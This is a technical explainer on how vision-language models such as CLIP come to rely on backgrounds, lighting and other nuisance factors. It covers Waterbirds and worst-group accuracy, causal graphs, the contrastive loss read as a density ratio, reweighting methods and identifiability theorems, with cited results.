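# Spurious correlations in vision-language models from background, lighting and other nuisance factors

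## What is a nuisance factor, and when does it mislead a model?

A vision-language model is a machine-learning model trained on images and text. CLIP-type models, named after the CLIP model that OpenAI published in 2021, score how well a picture and a phrase match. Multimodal language models take a picture as input and answer questions about it in words. Both kinds learn from very large collections of captioned pictures, where objects mostly appear in their usual surroundings, such as ducks on ponds and locomotives on rails. A model can therefore get many answers right by relying on the pond or the rails, but it may then fail when a duck is in a car park.

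*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined a photograph that CLIP had correctly labelled as a water ouzel, a small bird that lives along streams, and found that the label depended on the water around the bird. The method groups the patches of an image into regions, blocks one region at a time inside the model, and measures how much the match between image and label falls. An accuracy score would count this label as a success, but the same dependence on surroundings also causes errors. When the researchers used an image editor to move a barn spider to a beach, CLIP labelled it a crab. CLIP also labelled an African elephant, shown small beside a railway track, as a freight car.

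### Core features, nuisance factors and spurious correlations

A core feature is a visible property of the object that determines the correct answer, such as the shape of a duck's bill. A nuisance factor is a property of the image that does not determine the answer, such as the background, lighting or camera. A spurious correlation is an association between a nuisance factor and the label that holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. For example, cows usually appear on grass and penguins near snow, but a cow can also be photographed in snow. In medical images, the nuisance factor can be much harder to spot. Pneumonia, for instance, correlates with properties of X-ray images that result from how a hospital collects them and have nothing to do with the lungs.

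Both examples come from Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, who also give the idea a formal definition. Let y be the label, z the nuisance factor and x the image, and let e stand for a setting, such as the training set or the place where people later use the model. Then

pₑ(y, z, x) = p(y) · pₑ(z | y) · p(x | z, y)

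Only the middle term depends on the setting. Cows are equally common in every setting, and a cow on grass looks the same in each, but the proportion of cows that stand on grass varies. (A causal graph, whose arrows show which variables produce which others, can express the same assumption.) Within one setting, the grass helps predict the label, so the most accurate model for that setting uses it. Puli and colleagues construct a small numerical example in which the nuisance rises with the label in training and falls with it at test time. The best predictor for the training data then does worse on the test data than a predictor that ignores its input.

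By this definition, a nuisance factor misleads a model only if it predicted the label in training and that relation has since changed. A fall in accuracy alone is weak evidence of this. For example, a model may be sensitive to lighting and make more mistakes on dim photographs because they contain less detail, even if dim light was equally common for every class in training. If the model relies on a spurious correlation, its mistakes are mostly in favor of the class that usually accompanied the factor in training. A model trained on photographs of crabs on beaches, for instance, would label other animals on beaches as crabs.

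Results from Agarwal and colleagues help to separate changes that only make recognition harder from those that also push a model towards the background. They gave objects new backgrounds and then altered the pictures further. One of OpenAI's CLIP models was right on 52.2% of the pictures with new backgrounds. Turning those pictures upside down lowered its accuracy to 35.2%, but the share of its errors that they traced to the background hardly changed (15.6% before, 14.2% after). Shrinking the object within its scene lowered accuracy to 25.0% and raised the background's share of the errors to 33.9%. These shares depend on heatmaps and automatically drawn object outlines, so I would treat them as approximate.

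A model can be right to use context. If a hedge hides all but one ear of an animal in a sheepfold, "sheep" is a sensible answer because of the fold. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects errors that multimodal language models make on ordinary picture questions, and describes the cues behind them as "not necessarily irrelevant" but unreliable. In one example, a person holds an umbrella and the model answers that the weather is rainy, although the picture shows sunlight. Rain would have been a fair guess if the photograph had shown only the umbrella, so the model's mistake was to give the umbrella more weight than the sunlight. A fair test for spurious correlations should therefore show the core feature clearly, in surroundings that suggest a different answer.

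### How a CLIP-type model learns and classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. The model consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, its embedding, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The model compares an image embedding u with a text embedding v by the cosine of the angle between them:

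s(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training is contrastive, which means that it raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. Each step takes a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text. Of these N² combinations, N are real pairs and the other N² − N are wrong. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and text j, the loss that training minimises is

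L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first logarithm contains the probability the model gives to the right caption for image i among all captions in the batch. The second contains the probability of the right image for caption i. The learned temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. Radford and colleagues capped 1/τ at 100. At that cap, a lead of 0.05 in cosine similarity becomes odds of about 150 to 1.

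CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, and had to match each image with its own caption among all those in the batch. Anything in the picture that helps to identify the caption lowers the loss. If the caption mentions a gull and most other captions in the batch don't involve the coast, the sea in the picture narrows the choice about as well as the wings do. No term in the loss links a word to a part of the image. The encoder also compresses the scene into a single vector, and little information about location seems to survive. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, compared class names with the model's vectors for separate locations in a picture. In a photograph of a bird, CLIP matched "bird" at every location, including the background.

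To classify a picture, the user supplies a list of class names, and no labelled examples. This is zero-shot classification. The text encoder embeds a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and the model picks the class whose sentence lies closest to the picture:

ŷ = argmaxₖ s( f(x), g(tₖ) )

where f is the image encoder, g the text encoder and tₖ the sentence for class k. With this rule the best model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Because the rule compares classes with one another, a background matters only when it favours some of them. Water that brings a picture equally close to "gull" and to "sparrow" changes nothing, whereas a few hundredths more for "gull" can settle the answer.

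In a multimodal language model, the image encoder, often taken from a CLIP-type model, produces a vector for each patch of the picture instead of one vector for the whole. In a common design, a small connecting network converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them in sequence with the words of the question and generates an answer one word at a time. Other designs give layers inside the language model direct access to the image vectors. Neither approach uses a fixed list of classes or chooses the answer by cosine similarity. A nuisance factor can influence the answer through the image encoder and also through what the language model has learned from text alone, where umbrellas and rain also appear together.

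### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The best-known test of background dependence is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for image classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took bird photographs that came with exact outlines, cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, form the class "waterbird", and all other species are "landbirds". In the training split, 95% of the birds in each class have the matching background and 5% have the other one. In the validation and test splits, each class is divided equally between water and land, so the background does not predict the class.

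A group is all the images that share one combination of class and nuisance value, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The training set has 4,795 images, of which 56 are waterbirds on land. The other counts below are estimates from the 95:5 split. The last column shows the result of a crude rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy of the background rule |
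|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | about 1,060 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |
| Landbirds on land | about 3,500 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | about 180 | 0% |

The rule is right on 95% of the training images but does no better than chance on the test split. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%.

Real classifiers fail less completely, but the average can hide the failure just as well. Sagawa and colleagues further trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds until it classified every training image correctly. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

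The gap between average and worst-group scores was wider in two other training runs. With a strong penalty on large weights, the network scored 95.7% on average and 21.3% on its worst group. After a single pass through the data, it scored 93.8% and 6.7%. Across the three runs, the average varied by 3.5 points and the worst-group score by more than 53, so someone who saw only the averages would have thought the models were much alike.

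CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so any link it makes between birds and backgrounds comes from its web data. Ranasinghe and colleagues tested OpenAI's CLIP in 2022. It recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% of those on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% of those on water. Each class did better on its own background, which is the pattern a spurious correlation produces. If forest backgrounds only made birds harder to see, they would have lowered accuracy for landbirds too. Weighted by each group's share of the training split, accuracy averages about 96%, some 26 points above the figure for waterbirds on land, the worst group.

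This measurement is now dated, and its method was unusual. Ranasinghe and colleagues matched the text to separate locations in each picture, rather than applying the plain zero-shot rule. They used long lists of species names as prompts and discarded the locations that best fitted the word "background". They report that the results varied substantially with the choice of prompts. A CLIP model that they trained themselves on 12 million pairs did far worse under the same procedure, with accuracy falling from 80.2% for waterbirds on water to 48.1% for waterbirds on land. The effect had the same direction in both models, but its size evidently depends a good deal on the model and the prompts.

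## How does a causal model explain the dependence?

The simplest causal graph for photographs of objects has three variables, the class Y, the nuisance factor Z and the image X:

Y → X ← Z

The arrows describe what would change if someone intervened. If the bird on a beach had been a sparrow instead of a gull, or if the gull had been standing in a field, the picture would look different. But editing the picture would not change the bird or the beach. *PerceptionCLIP* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) starts from this graph to work out better prompts for CLIP.

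### Where the correlation comes from

In this graph the joint probability of the three variables is

p(y, z, x) = p(y) · p(z) · p(x | y, z)

Summing over all possible images gives p(y) · p(z), so Y and Z are independent. Gulls would appear by the sea no more often than sparrows do, and treating the sea as a sign of a gull would not help a model. The graph explains how the object and background both affect the image, but the correlation between them must have another source.

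Looking at a particular picture does link the two variables. Suppose a photograph shows a dark bird. The bird may belong to a black species, or the light may have been poor, and learning that the light was poor makes the black species less likely. Statisticians call X a collider because two arrows point to it. The link comes from how light and plumage produce an image. That process is the same in every collection of photographs, so a model benefits from using the link.

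*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes two mechanisms that can associate class and nuisance in the data. One is an unobserved common cause. For example, a trip to an estuary puts both waterbirds and water in front of the camera. The other is selection, where an item enters the dataset only if it meets a condition that depends on both variables. The paper's example is a set of film reviews limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the data.

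Selection alone can produce a correlation as strong as the one in Waterbirds. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds each spend half their time on water, and that a photo site keeps every picture of a bird in its expected place but only one in 19 of the others. Then 95% of the site's waterbird pictures will show the bird on water.

*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) argues for a common cause by elimination. A hand in the picture is correlated with the label "ladle", but the hand does not cause the object to be a ladle. If the correlation is not due to chance or selection on a shared outcome, something unobserved must cause both. I see no easy way to rule out selection for web photographs, since people choose what to photograph, post and caption.

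A test for the dependence does not need to establish which mechanism is at work. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually invariant if its prediction would stay the same when only Z changed. They prove that when the class produces the input, as in the graph above, such a predictor's predictions are independent of Z among inputs of the same class, which can be checked with ordinary data. This holds for both a common cause and selection, and it justifies comparing predictions for waterbirds on water with those for waterbirds on land. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because changes in individual predictions can cancel out across a group.

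### Models in which the association varies

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Causal Semantic Representation for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, object to the arrow from class to image. In a dataset, Y is a label that somebody wrote down. If a distracted photographer writes the wrong label, the picture stays the same, and if the camera's sensor breaks, the label stays the same. Both depend on the object itself. Their causal semantic generative model therefore has core factors c, such as the object's shape, which produce the image and the label, and nuisance factors z, which produce only the image:

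pₑ(c, z, x, y) = pₑ(c, z) · p(x | c, z) · p(y | c)

Only pₑ(c, z), the prior over combinations of core and nuisance factors, changes with the setting e. For example, desks usually stand in workspaces and beds in bedrooms, but a new collection of photographs may pair objects and rooms differently. This doesn't change what counts as a desk or how the camera works.

The best reading of an ambiguous picture can therefore change with the setting. Many methods for coping with new conditions learn one fixed function from pictures to features and apply it everywhere. Liu and colleagues give the example of a scrawled digit that could be a 3 or a 5. A good guess depends on how common each digit is, so a fixed function learned from the training set can be wrong where those frequencies differ. For an unknown setting, Liu and colleagues replace pₑ(c, z) with p(c) · p(z), which keeps the frequency of desks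 and of bedrooms but drops the association between them.

The causal model was tested on handwritten zeros and ones. In training, the zeros and ones were shifted about five pixels in opposite directions. In one test, where all digits stayed in their original positions, an ordinary network was right 42.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The causal model reached 81.4%, and 82.6% with the independent prior, so most of the gain came from modelling the two kinds of factor separately. Results on more realistic images were mixed. After training on other styles of picture, the version with the independent prior raised accuracy on cartoons from 77.9% to 84.6%, but on paintings only from 88.1% to 88.6%.

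If every desk were in a workspace and every bed in a bedroom, the labels "desk" and "bed" could equally refer to the rooms, and we couldn't rule this out by collecting more data of the same kind. Liu and colleagues prove that one training set can be enough to recover the core factors, under conditions that exclude this case.

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Causal Invariant Model*, explain why the prior changes. In their graph, a common cause U produces both c and z, and the setting affects both U and what U produces. Their example uses photographs of cats and dogs, where U is the time and weather in which a photographer goes out. A photographer who likes sunny mornings may take pictures of dogs on grass, while one who goes out on snowy evenings may take pictures of cats on snow.

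The method that follows from this graph needs training pictures from several settings in which the association differs. It fits a separate prior for each setting but uses the same p(x | c, z) and p(y | c) for all of them. To classify a new picture, it searches for the c and z that best explain it, then predicts the label from c alone.

On photographs of cats and dogs, Sun and colleagues' model was right 63.2% of the time after training on eight settings, compared with 60.3% for an ordinary network. With 14 settings, the figures were 66.4% and 59.3%. Sun and colleagues also made 120 pictures that combined the animal from one photograph with the scene from another. Their model classified 55% of these correctly, and the best of five rival methods classified 50% correctly. That difference of six pictures could easily be due to chance, so this test gives little evidence of how well the method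 handles swapped backgrounds.

### Adding the caption

CLIP-type models learn from captions instead of class labels, so the graph needs another variable for the caption, T. The class almost always affects the caption (Y → T), but the nuisance factor affects it only sometimes (Z → T), because writers choose what to mention. An and colleagues note that someone describing an upright picture may write "upright" or omit the orientation because it is so common.

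If a photo of a duck on a pond is captioned just "a duck", training can link the pond only to the word "duck". The caption "a duck in a car park" includes words for the background, so training can link the car park to those words.

Leaving out the obvious also makes usual surroundings more common among pictures with short captions than among all pictures. Suppose that 95% of duck photographs show water, and that writers mention the surroundings in 10% of these but in 60% of the others. Of all duck photographs, 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% then show water and have a caption that says only "a duck", while 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% have that caption but show no water. Water therefore appears in about 98% of the pictures with the short caption. I made up these rates, but water would be overrepresented in these pictures whenever writers mention unusual surroundings more often than usual ones.

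### A worked example

Suppose a picture shows a bird on water, and the bird is hard to make out. Its shape favours landbird 2 to 1, meaning that a landbird would produce such a shape twice as often as a waterbird. The two classes are equally common in training, and 95% of waterbirds but 5% of landbirds appear on water. By Bayes' rule, the odds of waterbird against landbird are

(0.5 × 0.95 × 1) : (0.5 × 0.05 × 2) = 0.95 : 0.10 = 9.5 : 1

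The best predictor for the training data therefore predicts "waterbird" with a confidence of 9.5/10.5, or about 90%. This confidence is correct on the training data, where nine in ten such pictures show waterbirds. If background and class were independent, the factors 0.95 and 0.05 would instead be equal and cancel, leaving odds of 1 to 2 and a 33% probability of a waterbird. In that setting, the trained model would still predict "waterbird" with 90% confidence, but it would be wrong two times out of three.

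The water multiplies the odds of waterbird over landbird by 19. The bird's shape can outweigh this if it favours landbird by more than 19 to 1, as a close view of a sparrow's beak might, but a distant or half-hidden bird would not provide that much evidence. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that shrinking an object within its scene raised the background's share of the errors.

In the actual Waterbirds training set, landbirds are more than three times as common as waterbirds, which favours the right answer here. But among training pictures with water backgrounds, waterbirds outnumber landbirds by roughly 6 to 1. The bird's shape halves those odds to 3 to 1, so the best prediction is still "waterbird", with about 75% confidence.

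### Why the prompt matters

In a CLIP-type model, the wording of the prompt can determine whether the factor of 19 enters the calculation. To see why, consider what the model learns when it matches an image x with one of N captions. The caption that belongs to the image is a draw from p(t | x). The others belong to other images, so they are draws from p(t), the distribution of captions overall. If caption j is the real one, the whole set of captions has probability

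p(tⱼ | x) · Πₖ≠ⱼ p(tₖ) = [p(tⱼ | x) / p(tⱼ)] · Πₖ p(tₖ)

The last product is the same whichever caption is real, so it cancels when the model compares candidates. Writing r(x, t) for the ratio p(t | x) / p(t), the probability that caption j is the real one is

r(x, tⱼ) / Σₖ r(x, tₖ)

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal these. The model computes its own probabilities by the same formula, with exp(s/τ) in place of r, where s is the cosine similarity and τ the temperature. At the optimum, then,

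s(x, t) / τ = log r(x, t) + constant

The half of the loss for choosing among captions would allow a different constant for each image, but the half for choosing among images rules this out. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (2024) gives the same optimum under the name pointwise mutual information. In *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025) extend the density-ratio reading to SigLIP, a related model that classifies each image-text pair separately.

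By Bayes' rule, r(x, t) also equals p(x | t) / p(x). In zero-shot classification the image is the same for every class, so p(x) drops out and the winning prompt is the one under which the image is most probable. If the prompt names only the class, and pictures with that caption are typical of the class, this probability is

p(x | y) = Σ_z p(z | y) · p(x | y, z)

The term p(z | y) is the share of the class that appears with each background. In the worked example, only water contributes to the sum, because a bird on land does not produce a picture of water. The ratio is again 0.95 × 1 to 0.05 × 2, so the model predicts waterbird with 90% confidence.

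If both prompts include the water, as in "a waterbird on water" and "a landbird on water", the score depends on p(x | y, z), which does not contain p(z | y). How often each class appears on water therefore no longer affects the score. The waterbird and landbird scores are in the ratio 1 to 2, so the probability of a waterbird is 33%.

Very small differences in similarity separate the two answers. With 1/τ at CLIP's cap of 100, odds of 9.5 to 1 for waterbird correspond to a similarity lead of log(9.5)/100, or about 0.023. When the prompt includes the background, landbird leads by about 0.007.

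### Where real models depart from the ideal

A trained model only approximates the optimal score, because it has to express every log ratio as a similarity between two vectors of limited length and it learns from a finite set of pairs. Pictures of waterbirds in forests are rare, so a model has few examples from which to learn p(x | y, z) in the cases where naming the background in the prompt should help most.

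Uchiyama and colleagues provide some evidence that the scores are useful as density ratios. They trained new CLIP models on 12 million image-text pairs, weighting each picture by how well an existing CLIP model matched it to a prompt such as "A photo of pets". On a test of pet breeds, accuracy was 2 to 8 percentage points higher than without the weights at checkpoints partway through training. To avoid numerical overflow, however, they lowered the scale factor in the weights from almost 100 to 10, which turns a ratio of 1,000 into about 2. The experiment therefore supports the ranking of the pictures much more than the size of the ratios.

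The derivation also assumes that the text embedding changes when a prompt names the nuisance factor. Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, compared CLIP's embeddings of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches with its embeddings of detailed captions for them. Within a class, the image embeddings shifted markedly with the style of picture, but the text embeddings hardly changed, even though the captions described the style. If adding "a sketch" to a prompt barely moves its embedding, the score cannot change from p(x | y) to p(x | y, z) as the ideal requires. These results are for style, and words for backgrounds may have a stronger effect.

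### Nuisance-randomized distillation

Another way to remove p(z | y) is to train a model as if class and nuisance had been independent all along. Puli and colleagues propose this for image classifiers in general, under the name nuisance-randomized distillation. They define a nuisance-randomized distribution,

p⊥(x, y, z) = p(x | y, z) · p_train(z) · p(y)

which keeps the way classes and backgrounds produce images but pairs them at random. In the worked example, the best predictor under p⊥ gives the 33% answer.

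Even when classes and nuisances are paired at random, a model can learn features that mix the two. Suppose a feature equals y + z plus some noise. When z is independent of y, the feature rises with y and helps to predict it. In a setting where z is about −2y, the same feature falls as y rises, and a predictor that relies on it will be wrong. Puli and colleagues therefore restrict the model to "uncorrelating representations", which are summaries r(x) of the image for which, under p⊥, z adds no information about y once r(x) is known. If a second feature equals y − z plus some noise, the sum of the two features is such a summary, because z cancels.

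For any summary of this kind, they prove a guarantee that covers every setting in which only pₑ(z | y) has changed. If Perfₑ is the expected log-probability that a predictor gives to the correct label in setting e (up to a constant that depends only on e), then

Perfₑ(p⊥(y | r(x))) = Perfₑ(p(y)) + Eₑ[ KL( p(r | y, z) ‖ Σ_y′ p(y′) p(r | y′, z) ) ]

KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the predictor does at least as well as one that ignores the image and uses only the class frequencies. If one uncorrelating summary makes all the others redundant, it is the best of them in every setting. Puli and colleagues show that one can find an equally good summary by maximizing its information about the label under p⊥.

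The first step of the method is to approximate p⊥, either by generating new images or by giving each training image the weight p(y) / p_train(y | z). In the worked example, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and a landbird on water gets 0.5/0.05 = 10. The landbird's weight is 19 times as large, which cancels the factor of 19 from the background. The second step is to train a classifier on the weighted data, with a penalty if the label and the summary together carry information about the nuisance.

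For their hardest test, Puli and colleagues mixed two collections of chest X-rays, MIMIC and CheXpert. In training, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones from CheXpert, and they reversed these proportions in the test. Both classes were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. They used the outer border of each image as the nuisance, because it shows no lung but carries traces of how a hospital took the picture. An ordinary network scored 89% on held-out images from the training mix and 37% on the test. The weighted version of the method scored 61% on the test. The version that generated images scored 41%, below guessing, which shows that the guarantee offers little protection when the approximation of p⊥ is poor. Puli and colleagues say the accuracy is too low for clinical use.

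The method did better on birds. It raised accuracy from 66% to 83% on a version of Waterbirds where the background matched the bird in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. A model trained on equally mixed backgrounds reached 90%.

This approach requires knowing the nuisance for every training image, or at least having a proxy such as the border. It can't correct for a nuisance that nobody has identified and that leaves no trace in the border. Every combination of class and nuisance must also be possible, because weighting can't supply images that don't exist. The class frequencies must stay the same in the new setting, or the user must know the new ones. In a clinic, for example, the share of patients with pneumonia may change with the season.

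The trained classifier does not need the nuisance as an input. But Puli and colleagues show that if the user knows the nuisance at test time, the best predictor is p⊥(y | x, z), which uses both the image and the nuisance. An ideal CLIP-type model would compute the same probability from prompts that name both class and background, provided the classes are equally common.

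## Does training on captions remove nuisance factors?

Captions leave out most of what a camera records. Someone who writes "a duck on a pond" rarely adds the angle of the sun or the make of the camera. Details the caption never mentions seem useless for matching it to the picture, so one might expect contrastive training to discard them. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul et al., 2023) proves a version of this. The theorem gives some reason to expect training to discard lighting, but much less reason to expect it to discard backgrounds, because captions often mention them.

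### What contrastive training recovers

The theorem describes each image-caption pair by hidden variables. Content, c, is identical for the image and the caption. Style, s, affects both but can differ between them, as when a writer's word for a colour is only approximate. Some factors, m₁, affect only the image, and others, m₂, affect only the caption, such as its phrasing. The image x₁ and the caption x₂ are then

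x₁ = f₁(c, s, m₁),  x₂ = f₂(c, s̃, m₂)

where s̃ is an altered copy of s. Content may influence style, but m₁ and m₂ are independent of everything else.

With a very large number of mismatched pairs, and with distance as the measure of similarity, the contrastive loss approaches

L = E‖g₁(x₁) − g₂(x₂)‖ − ½ [ H(g₁(x₁)) + H(g₂(x₂)) ]

Here g₁ and g₂ are the image and text encoders, and H is entropy, which grows as the embeddings spread out. The first term is smallest when the two embeddings of every pair coincide. An image embedding that varied with m₁ would differ from its caption's embedding, because the caption contains no information about m₁. Encoding style would also separate the embeddings of some pairs, because style sometimes differs between an image and its caption. The entropy terms prevent the encoders from discarding everything, since the embeddings can fill the available space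 evenly only if they use all of the content.

Daunhawer and colleagues prove that encoders which minimise this loss "block-identify" the content, meaning that g₁(x₁) = h(c) for some invertible function h. The embedding contains all of the content and nothing else, but h may mix the parts of the content.

The proof requires several conditions:

- The functions f₁ and f₂ are smooth and invertible, so the image always reveals its hidden variables exactly.
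- All hidden variables are continuous, and every combination of their values is possible.
- Every style variable has some chance of differing between image and caption.
- The embedding has exactly as many dimensions as the content.

In simulations, Daunhawer and colleagues tried to predict the hidden variables from the trained embeddings and measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and about 0 for guessing. R² was between 0.95 and 1.00 for content, and 0.00 in every simulation for the factors specific to one side. For style, it was 0.00 when all the hidden variables were independent, 0.56 when variables of the same kind were correlated, and 0.87 when content influenced style.

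Another experiment used rendered scenes in which a spotlight lit an object, such as a cow or a teapot, in front of a coloured background. The captions gave the object's shape, position and approximate colour, but never the background colour, the spotlight's position or the object's rotation. The encoder mostly discarded those last three factors, however many dimensions its embedding had. It kept shape and position once it had three or four dimensions, and with more dimensions it also kept the object's colour.

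### Object, background and lighting

The encoder dropped the rendered backgrounds because no caption described them. If captions always named the object and the background but never the lighting, the object and background would both be content. By the theorem, the encoder should then keep them and drop the lighting.

Let o be 1 for a duck and −1 for a goose, and let b be 1 for water and −1 for land. (The theorem needs continuous values, but two-valued ones are easier to follow.) One embedding that satisfies the theorem is (o + b, o − b):

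| Picture | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Duck on water | (2, 0) |
| Duck on land | (0, 2) |
| Goose on water | (0, −2) |
| Goose on land | (−2, 0) |

The embedding determines both the bird and the background, but neither coordinate gives the bird alone. A classifier could still recover the bird by taking half the sum of the coordinates. The theorem permits this kind of entanglement, and it does not determine how much water in an image affects the image's match with a prompt that names only the duck.

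The background is closer to style than to content, because real captions mention it only sometimes. In the strict version of the theorem, the embedding leaves out style because it is too small to encode it. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that without a limit on capacity, contrastive training can encode any factor that the image and caption share.

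Lighting may also survive, because photographs violate the condition that the image reveals its content exactly. Suppose people mostly photograph owls at night, and a picture shows a blurred shape in dim light. The dim light makes the word "owl" more probable. The optimal contrastive score derived in the previous section depends on the caption's probability given the image, so it changes with the light even if no caption mentions light. This makes it easier to understand why real encoders retain traces of the camera.

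An encoder that ignored lighting would still give owls a distinctive embedding, and someone who knew that owls appear at night could predict dim light from it. This resembles the simulation in which content influenced style. Being able to predict a nuisance factor from an embedding is therefore weak evidence that the encoder responds to that factor. A better test is to change the factor while keeping the object the same.

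### A model without a single causal direction

The theorem assumes that a single process generates every image-text pair. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond DAGs* that web data come from several processes. The image influences the text when a person captions an existing photograph, but the text influences the image when an image generator works from a written prompt. A shared topic, such as a sports event, may also produce both, so no single directed graph fits all the pairs.

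Their latent partial causal model gives the image and the text separate meaning variables, z_x and z_t, and joins them by an edge without an arrow. Each side also has its own private factors, such as visual artefacts or sentence structure. The main version places z_x uniformly on a sphere and assumes that

p(z_t | z_x) ∝ exp(k z_t · z_x)

so the text's meaning is usually close to the image's meaning, and k sets how close. If the functions that generate images and texts are invertible and differentiable, contrastive training recovers

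f_x(x) = A z_x + b

where f_x is the image encoder, A is an orthogonal matrix and b is a constant vector. Up to that constant, the embedding is therefore a rotated or reflected copy of the hidden meaning. Daunhawer and colleagues' result allows any invertible distortion, so this one is considerably stronger.

If the hidden variables are also mutually independent, a standard procedure called independent component analysis can undo the rotation and separate them. But objects and backgrounds in web photographs are not independent. The association between ducks and ponds, which causes the problem, violates the assumption the procedure needs to separate them.

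Liu and colleagues nonetheless found that the procedure helped with a pretrained CLIP model. They trained a simple classifier on two labelled pictures per ImageNet class. Separating the components before training, after a preliminary rotation of the data, raised accuracy from 45.0% to 46.6% on ImageNet and from 32.5% to 37.1% on average across four altered versions of the dataset. The gains suggest that CLIP's embeddings have some of the predicted structure. The altered versions include sketches and other unusual pictures, but do not isolate the effects of background or lighting.

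### Captions that describe part of a picture

Two captions of the same picture may have little in common. *SmartCLIP* (Xie, Kong et al., 2025) gives the example of a teddy bear sitting on a chair and holding a pen. One caption mentions the bear and the pen, and another the bear and the chair. An encoder that has to place the picture close to both captions may lose information about the pen and the chair, since each appears in only one of them.

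SmartCLIP represents the omissions by a mask m, a list of zeros and ones:

z_T = z_I ⊙ m

The list z_I contains all of the image's concepts, and ⊙ means that the mask keeps some entries and sets the rest to zero. Lighting is a factor outside z_I that affects only the image. During training, a separate network estimates the mask from the caption, and the model compares the caption with only the selected dimensions of the image embedding. A penalty favours masks that select few dimensions.

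Xie and colleagues prove that the ideal version recovers the concepts in each caption, and the union and overlap of the concepts in several captions. It can therefore isolate "bear" even if no caption mentions only a bear. It could isolate "duck" in the same way from captions such as "a duck on a pond" and "a duck beside a boat". If the mask for "a duck" selected only the dimensions for the bird, the pond could no longer affect the score.

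This proof also assumes that the hidden variables can be recovered exactly from each image, and that every mask is possible with every set of image concepts. Caption writers may mention a pond less often than a car park, but they must sometimes mention each. If they never mentioned the usual surroundings of ducks, the condition would fail for pictures of ducks in those surroundings, where it matters most.

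The reported improvements are in finding the right picture for a given text. Xie and colleagues raised accuracy from 78.2% to 98.7% for long captions and from 56.1% to 66.0% for short ones. A model can find the right picture while relying on the background, so these large gains are not evidence that the masks separate animals from their surroundings.

### The case that contrastive training helps

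If an embedding keeps both object and background, the prediction depends on how much weight each receives when the prompt names only the object. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) calculates these weights for a simplified model and compares the result with supervised training, which learns from class labels.

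Their first data model has two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. Each picture has two features:

z_core = y + noise with variance σ²
z_spu = a + noise with a much smaller variance

The first feature represents the animal and the second represents its background. In training, a equals y with a probability p close to 1. At test time, a is randomly 1 or −1, regardless of the class. The captions record both features exactly, including the individual variation in each. The encoders are linear, the loss is a simplified version of CLIP's, and the model has many more parameters than training examples.

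Under these assumptions, the similarity of an image and a text is a weighted sum of products of their features. Each weight is the covariance, in the training data, between one feature of the images and one feature of the captions. The prompt for a class contains the average core feature of the class and a background value of zero. The model therefore predicts class 1 when

(1 + σ²) · z_core + (2p − 1) · z_spu > 0

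The more the animals' appearance varies within a class (the variance σ²), the more weight the encoder gives to the animal. Xue and colleagues call the mechanism intra-class contrasting. Training compares a photograph of one cow with the captions of other cows, so the encoder has to learn what distinguishes them. If every cow stands on similar grass, the grass does not help tell them apart. A supervised classifier never has to tell two cows apart, so it can rely on the grass, which is a more consistent sign of the label than the cows' varied appearance.

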